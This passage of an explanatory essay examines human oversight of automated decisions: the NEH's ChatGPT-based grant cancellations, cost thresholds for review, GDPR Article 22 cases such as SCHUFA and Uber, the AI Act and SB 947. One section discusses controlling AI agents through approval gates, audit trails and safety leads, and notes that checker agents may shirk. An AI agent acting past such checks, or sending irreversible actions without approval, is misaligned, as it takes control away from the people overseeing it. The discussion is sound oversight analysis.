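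Some evidence was lost because McDonald had set messages on the Signal app to delete automatically after a few days, according to Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a history of the case up to March 2026. McMahon criticised the government's record-keeping but refused to impose sanctions. The plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone deleted them to keep them out of court.

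Her order requires the government to withdraw the termination notices and inform every affected recipient. It also bars officials from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. It does not require immediate payment, and recipients seeking payment under their grant agreements may have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. The order imposes no personal penalty on Fox, Cavanaugh or McDonald.

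The ruling came too late for some recipients to carry out their projects as planned. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor of English, had won a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft and the trade in antiquities. According to her complaint, the NEH required her to take a year's leave for the project. The grant would have run from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, ending a week before McMahon ruled.

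WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reported that evening that it was unclear whether the government would appeal. The scholarly societies among the plaintiffs had already appealed in August 2025, after McMahon dismissed their broader claims about the dismantling of the agency.

### A decision system without a purchase or a test

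The Canadian visa software went through an impact assessment and a peer review, and Kentucky's courts adopted a risk tool that others had built and studied. Such checks usually take place when an institution buys or introduces a system. There was no such point for Fox's system, because ChatGPT was already available and he turned it into a grant classifier with a question he could write in a minute and change just as quickly. McDonald didn't know the system existed, so he could hardly have asked for a test of it.

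It may be more practical for an agency to set conditions for terminating a grant than to ban chatbots from official decisions, since staff can use chatbots on their own phones and many uses are harmless. The agency could require a grant-specific finding, signed by someone who has opened the file, before anyone sends a termination notice. This rule would apply equally whether the decision came from a keyword search, a chatbot or a prejudiced official. Darapaneni and colleagues draw a similar distinction between access control, which limits the data a system can reach, and action control, which limits what it may do with that data when it acts.

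Hill hypothesizes that cheap classification may also lead institutions to judge things they used to leave alone. He draws an analogy with the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can raise its total consumption. A firm might check all its transactions instead of a tenth of them, or assess a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three. Hill has not tested the idea, and he expects it to fail where preparing evidence and handling exceptions cost more than running the model.

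More checking can help an applicant if it catches mistakes. But Hill also warns that it can apply a badly specified criterion to every case, and that machines may work from summaries that omit important qualifications. Both happened at the NEH. A reviewer who misunderstood DEI would have misjudged one batch of files, but Fox sent the chatbot the same question with every grant description.

### When software should act, recheck or ask a person

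A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how doubtful a case is. The whaling museum and a training course on diversity would both have come back as "Yes", so Fox could not have sent only the borderline cases to McDonald. Hill describes Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that attaches a probability to each decision. An institution can then let software act on the clear cases and send the others for review.

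Where to set the thresholds depends on what a mistake costs. Let $q$ be the chance that an action is wrong and $L$ the loss if it is. A second automated check costs $r$ and catches a share $s$ of the errors. A person costs $m$ and catches a larger share $t$. The expected cost is $qL$ for acting at once, $r + (1-s)qL$ for a recheck and $m + (1-t)qL$ for asking a person. A recheck becomes worthwhile, and then a person becomes better than a recheck, when $q$ exceeds

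$$\frac{r}{sL} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m-r}{(t-s)L}$$

respectively, provided the first value is the smaller.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a recheck costs $1 and catches 30% of errors, while review by a person costs $50 and catches 80%. Before a $60,000 grant is cancelled, a person should review the decision if the chance of a mistake is above about one in 600. For filing a letter, where a mistake costs $100 to correct, the software should act without either check if the chance of a mistake is below 3%.

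The calculation is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. A model with a wrong definition of DEI can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, and a second model given the same question and short description will probably make the same error. A person who sees only that description may make it too.

Limits on single actions can also fail to catch a large batch of small ones. The cancelled grants averaged roughly $70,000, so a rule requiring approval for any cancellation above $100,000 could have allowed many of the cancellations without review, even though the grants totalled over $100 million. An institution therefore needs a second limit on the number or total value of similar actions within, say, a week.

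### Agents and shared responsibility

Fox still had to paste in the descriptions, copy out the answers, compile the lists and handle the emails. These steps gave him chances to stop and check, which he ignored. An *agent* is a language model that can use tools such as databases and email and work through many steps without further instructions. It could do all of these tasks in one run, and those chances might not arise unless someone builds them in.

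An agent should have to stop for human approval just before the step that is hardest to undo. It could read every grant file and draft every letter without much danger if it could not send the letters. Requiring approval at every step would probably protect people less, because an official who has to approve hundreds of harmless database searches will soon approve everything. Darapaneni and colleagues also recommend a record that runs from the source data to the action, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. With such a record, the plaintiffs could have learnt, without months of litigation, where the "DEI Rationale" column came from.

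Institutions can also divide the work among several agents. For example, one could classify the grants, another check the classifications and a third write the letters. If each agent leaves the checking to the others, this could be less safe than using a single agent, even though it looks safer. Psychologists call the same pattern among people diffusion of responsibility.

A moderate loss of effort can cancel the benefit of a second checker. If two independent agents each catch 40% of errors, together they catch 64%. But if each checks half as thoroughly because the other is there, and catches only 20%, together they catch 36%, which is less than the 40% one agent would catch working alone.

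Srinivasan and colleagues found that group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Teams did better when one agent was explicitly made safety lead, or when a coordinating agent published a safety specification for the others. These were software and consulting tasks, so the size of the effect may differ in public administration. Either remedy is still easy enough to try, and to test by planting wrong classifications in a batch and counting how many the team stops.

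People at the NEH passed responsibility along in much the same way. Staff supplied ratings for others to use, Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", and McDonald told Fox that the decision was Fox's. A dedicated checker among the agents might catch more errors, but it can't be held accountable in court or fired. An institution that uses agents therefore also needs a named official who can stop the letters and must explain them. The NEH had such an official by law, but in practice he could not stop the letters in April 2025.

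## Laws that require a human in the decision

The chairman of the NEH had the legal power to cancel grants, but other people made the choice. In a German case, a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency whose scores settled most loan applications. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients decided whom to do business with.

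An administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be a decision.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union reads this as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on an exception must still offer safeguards, including the chance for the person to have a human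 intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

SCHUFA's argument would have left a gap in this protection. If the bank makes the decision, the agency has only done preparatory work and Article 22 doesn't apply to it. The bank could then say that an employee signed the refusal, so its decision wasn't solely automated. Article 22 would then not have protected OQ, even though she was refused a loan because of a computer's calculation.

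The CJEU avoided this by looking at what the score did. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to cover calculating a probability. SCHUFA's software did that calculation automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score affected the applicant significantly. The agency therefore makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender draws on strongly.

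The court also had a practical reason for treating SCHUFA's score as a decision. A person subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ that information, and the bank generally wouldn't have had it. Under the ruling, the duty to provide it falls on SCHUFA, which knows the weights used in the score.

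Credit scoring remains possible under the judgment. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. The judges there had doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

### A lender that refuses nearly every low score

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, and 200 of the applicants have a credit agency score below its threshold. Employees open all 200 files and refuse 196. After SCHUFA, Article 22 still applies to the agency despite the employees' review, because the score played the determining role. But if a second bank buys the same scores, treats them as one consideration among several and lends to 80 of its 200 low scorers, the agency may not have made any decision about that bank's customers. The agency's legal duties thus depend on how its clients use the score. It can't see this in its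 own data, so it would have to ask them or treat every score as a decision.

The first bank could rely on an exception and give refused applicants access to someone who can reverse the refusal. It could also try to give its employees' review more weight, so that the score no longer determines the result. The CJEU set no percentage at which a score determines the result, and a percentage would be a poor test. Neither the bank's 98% refusal rate nor the Spanish police's 95% acceptance rate shows whether staff defer to the score or would have reached the same result without it.

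The bank could measure how much the score affects its staff's decisions by hiding it from them in a random half of the low-score files. If staff refuse 98 of 100 applicants when they see the score and 95 of 100 when they don't, the score changes very little. If they refuse only 60 without it, the score accounts for 38 refusals per 100 applicants. The CJEU had no such experiment and relied on the Wiesbaden court's findings.

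The bank may still refuse nearly all low scorers if an exception applies and the safeguards are in place. OQ gains an explanation that might reveal a wrong entry in her file, and access to a person who can act on it. A public body would more often need the exception for decisions that a law authorises. Mrs Dunn's city, for example, would need a law that permits refusals no official has read and protects the people who receive them.

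### What Uber had to prove about its reviewers

Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a decision process that did include people. London drivers, backed by a union, had sued the ride services Uber and Ola. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team then reviewed the findings, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The lower court had accepted this as human intervention because the two employees made the final decision, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *March 2021*. On appeal, three of the four drivers won.

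The appeal judges accepted that there was a risk team in Kraków, but Uber had not shown that the team's reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation by Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes the lack of examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a blocked driver and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing that account, which made it plausible that a human had really intervened.

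An interview can give the reviewer information that the software lacked. If the software flags two accounts for using the same phone, for example, the driver can explain that he and his brother share one. Metikoš (2023) points out in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that, under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the reviewer also needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Still, the interview was fairly weak evidence. A company could talk to every driver for five minutes and never change a result, so a court would learn more from how often such conversations changed the outcome.

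The same rulings required the companies to disclose the factors behind their automated decisions and the approximate weight of each, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Trade secrets didn't justify withholding everything. But the court gave drivers a right to this information only when a decision was solely automated. Metikoš objects that software may play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. He prefers the approach of the Austrian authority, which granted a request for an explanation in 2020 even though the decision wasn't fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, a company that can prove it has a human in the loop has to explain less about its software.

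In February 2025, the CJEU clarified what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Sending her a formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation. An explanation such as "you would have passed with an income €200 higher" lets an applicant notice that the agency has recorded her income wrongly, but doesn't help her judge whether income should count so heavily.

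Uber was slow to comply with the Amsterdam ruling and incurred a €584,000 penalty in October 2023, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator CNIL. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. The authority found no human intervention when Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings. Uber is appealing, calls the fine disproportionate and says that people now take part in these decisions, according to Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*.

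The cheapest response to such a fine is to add human reviewers, so the earlier ruling on symbolic review still matters. For some decisions, adding reviewers would be impractical. A Dutch collective claim, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 by using software to set drivers' pay for each trip and allocate rides. Nobody could review every ride offer before it reaches a driver, so if the claim succeeds, Uber will need a valid exception or a different system.

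### Newer duties in Europe, Britain and California

A law that applies only to solely automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add a person who changes nothing. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the term *quasi-automation* for an otherwise automated process in which a human rubber-stamps the result. One of his examples is border control, where a guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Newer laws are more specific about what the human should contribute.

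Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many credit and recruitment tools, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

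*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that this may protect people better than Article 22, which as worded depends only on whether a human was present. For example, a clerk who has to sign 500 refusals a day is in the loop, while a supervisor who signs none but studies 20 and can stop the whole batch is only on the loop. Yet the supervisor is more likely to discover that the software has misread a form.

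Satisfying one law doesn't guarantee compliance with the other. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that after SCHUFA, an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still make an automated decision under Article 22. For example, a bank might train its loan officers well and give them an override button, but they might still refuse almost everyone with a low score. Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, as Qazi's experiment with doctors trained in AI showed.

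The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and recruitment. On the same day, it proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. That would help the bank in the example, because an applicant could no longer argue that automation was unnecessary merely by pointing to the bank's loan officers.

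The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". Organisations may make most such decisions if they tell people about them, hear their views and provide a human who can intervene. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the Act's threshold is vague and that the safeguards no longer apply once a human's involvement counts as meaningful. The paper considers systems that send uncertain predictions to a person and let confident ones through with a quick approval. If 900 of 1,000 cases get only the quick approval, careful review of the other 100 does not help those 900 people.

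California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). It bars employers from relying *solely* on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies on one *primarily*, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds misleading.

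| Law | What it asks | What the affected person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Was the decision based solely on automated processing? | An explanation, a human who can intervene and a chance to contest |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Can people oversee the system effectively? | Protection through the system's design; a separate article gives a right to an explanation |
| UK Act of 2025 | Was there meaningful human involvement? | If not, information, a hearing and human intervention |
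| California, SB 947 | Did the employer rely on software solely or primarily? | Corroboration, then a notice and, on request, a description of the data |

A corroboration requirement goes further than requiring a human to be present, because the reviewer must find independent support outside the algorithm's output. SmarterArticles describes an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore that dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in just over a year. Software tracked their productivity and generated the warnings, and supervisors could override it. If the software reports that a worker was idle for 50 minutes, a manager's evaluation based on the same dashboard adds no independent evidence. The reviewer would learn much more from a colleague who remembers that the conveyor belt had broken down.

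The distinction between sole and primary reliance also leaves a loophole. An employer can say that the score was one factor among several, and then it owes the worker neither corroboration nor a notice, so the worker may never learn that there was a score to dispute. An earlier bill would have required employers to tell workers about such systems in advance, but Newsom vetoed it in 2025. Workers can't sue under SB 947, and penalties go up to $500 per violation. At one violation each, 300 unlawful dismissals would cost an employer at most $150,000, far less than Uber's fine.

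SB 947 doesn't cover hiring, but European regulators plan to take action on it in 2027. The SCHUFA reasoning could apply to companies that rank candidates for employers. If an employer invites the top 20 of 400 applicants to interview and never opens the other files, the ranking has in effect determined the outcome for the other 380.

### Green's case against oversight rules

All these laws assume that the right person can make an automated decision safer. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. He argues that most people can't provide the oversight these rules require. Much of the research on bail judges and on reviewers in experiments supports him, although a minority of judges overrode the algorithm well.

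His second objection is that such rules are harmful as well as ineffective. When an agency may use a tool as long as a human oversees it, the agency no longer has to show that the tool is any good. Washington State, for example, allows its agencies to use facial recognition in high-impact decisions if these are subject to "meaningful human review". Suppose an agency's system makes many false matches. The legislature could demand a better system or forbid this use, but the review clause makes both seem less urgent. When an officer confirms a false match and arrests the wrong person, the agency and the vendor can say that the officer had the final word, which makes him the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

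This argument depends on what agencies would do without the oversight rule. The rule weakens protection if agencies would otherwise have to defend the tool on its merits, but if they would otherwise use it with no human at all, a mediocre reviewer may be better than nothing. Green's survey shows what the policies require, but it can't show what agencies would do without them. The answer probably differs between a contested policing tool and a routine benefits calculator.

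Green proposes replacing the general faith in human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, the agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Adding a human doesn't make an algorithm acceptable if the algorithm violates rights or is untrustworthy. Second, the agency publishes the justification, and may use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

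Australia's aged care tool would have had trouble with the first stage, because the department's consultants had not judged whether it could work without a human decision-maker. Public approval is less certain to catch such a problem because, according to one member, the Senate committee that examined the aged care Rules didn't foresee the ban on overrides. The procedure also wouldn't have caught Fox's use of ChatGPT at the NEH, which even the agency's chairman didn't know about.

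More generally, the evidence Green asks for often comes only from using the algorithm. A strict ban on use before approval would rule out trials like Dane County's, so the procedure needs a way to approve limited trials. The procedure also requires justification for the algorithm but not for officials who have been deciding the same cases badly for decades. If the software would have done better, the delay harms the people those officials treat wrongly.

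### A person who can hear an appeal

Green's evidence mostly concerns people who oversee an algorithm's outputs. There is a separate case for involving a human when the affected person asks. Green cites Aziz Huq's doubts about a general right to a human decision, and Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. These positions are compatible, since a parking permit may need no human, while a refusal of disability support should probably be reviewable by someone who can consider circumstances the form doesn't cover.

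An appeal also changes the reviewer's task. An official with forty files has to guess which one contains the error, but an applicant who appeals can often show the reviewer where it is. Mrs Dunn, for example, can bring her payslip and point to the word "arrears".

In the first section's example, officers reviewed all 10,000 files but reduced the number of errors only from 500 to 495. Suppose instead that nobody reviews the files, that all 500 errors are wrongful refusals, and that 18% of the people affected appeal, the same share as for American nursing-home refusals. If the person who hears the appeals corrects 80% of these cases, 72 people get the correct result, far more than the five helped by reviewing every file. That person also has fewer files to consider and more time for each. But 410 people never appeal, and the appeals process can't help them unless the city searches for others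 with the same problem. After Mrs Dunn's appeal, for example, the city could look for every applicant whose latest month was unusually high.

An agency that hears objections still needs random checks, because applicants would never object to errors in their favour. The person who hears an objection also needs the power to depart from the software's formula, which reviewers in Australian aged care presumably lack.

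Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that some decisions must keep a human answerable however capable the software becomes, because accountability is part of what makes governing legitimate. On this view, even if a model decided every asylum case correctly, a person would still have to be answerable for explaining its decisions. Green's evidence about poor reviewers doesn't undermine this argument, but his point about blame still applies. If the answerable human is a clerk who can't change anything, the public can only punish someone who has no power to correct the fault. The duty makes more sense for an official who can suspend the system or change its rules.

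### How compulsory software shapes the record

Courts and tribunals usually review a decision through its file, which software may have shaped. In the United States, officials who make the initial decision on a disability claim must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how eCAT takes examiners through the five legal steps for assessing a claim, with set screens and required fields. The tool then produces a standard explanation, which becomes the agency's official account and an important part of what judges later review.

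The examiner still makes the decision, which satisfies a law that requires only that a human take part. Talbert is concerned about lines of reasoning that the statute allows but the screens don't. Suppose an examiner thinks a man can't hold a job because his painkillers make him drowsy every afternoon, but the screens offer only categories for lifting, standing and walking. If the examiner picks the nearest category, the explanation will contain an ordinary finding about physical strength. A judge would see no mention of the drowsiness and couldn't tell that the software had no category for it.

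In Talbert's example, the Social Security Administration changed eCAT in version 9.0 so that examiners could no longer inadvertently use one particular rule to direct a determination. It did this without amending the regulation. The change may only have stopped a common legal mistake, and Talbert does not report how many claims, if any, came out differently. But it shows that the agency can change how examiners across the country apply a rule by updating their software. Immigration and Customs Enforcement went further when it removed the "release" recommendation from its risk tool, because that took away a possible result as well as a reason.

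American agencies must normally publish a draft of a binding rule and invite public comment. Talbert argues that some software changes should go through the same procedure if officials have to use the tool in decisions that affect legally protected interests, the tool rules out lawful reasoning across many cases, and its text becomes part of the record for the courts. An agency could answer that eCAT only organises the work, which is surely true of most screens. The agency could also reduce the problem by giving examiners a free-text field for reasons that fit none of the screens and including that text in the explanation.

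### What an outside reviewer needs to see

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records *from* a system, which show what it did in a given case, and records *about* it, which show how an organisation built and tested it. An outside reviewer usually needs both. The reviewer can use a log to confirm that the software gave Mrs Dunn a score of 71, but needs a design document to find out why the city chose 70 as the threshold.

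For a single decision, the useful questions are fairly concrete:

| Question | Record that can answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the software work from? | The input data, their source and date |
| What did it produce? | The output, the software version and the threshold in force |
| What could the official see and do? | A copy of the screen, including the options it offered, and the official's powers |
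| Did the official consider the case? | The documents opened, any contact with the applicant, and reasons in the official's own words |
| Did review ever change anything? | Overrides across many cases, who approved them and what happened afterwards |

Software can log that an official opened a payslip at 10:14, but the official has to write down why he thought it didn't matter. A law that demands reasons only for overrides makes disagreeing with the software more work than agreeing, as in the housing office. An agency could also ask for a short reason in a random sample of acceptances. It should make sure that the official writes the reason before the software suggests one, since otherwise the record may contain a fluent explanation that nobody at the agency had in mind.

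The Uber case depended on records of this kind. A table of interviews, showing how many saved a driver's account, might have convinced the Amsterdam judges that the Kraków team did real work, or confirmed that it didn't. The records also have to reach someone who can use them, which took a court order in the NEH case.

More detailed logging can have drawbacks. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence that employees resist some record-keeping. They describe how organisations rearrange work to produce the required records, and how staff then adapt to being recorded. If an agency treats ten minutes with a file as proof of careful review, officials will learn to leave files open while they do something else. Managers could also use a log of every click for surveillance, for example to find the officials who override the algorithm most often. An agency could reduce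 that risk by giving auditors and courts access to the individual records, while showing managers who set pay and targets only totals for the whole office.
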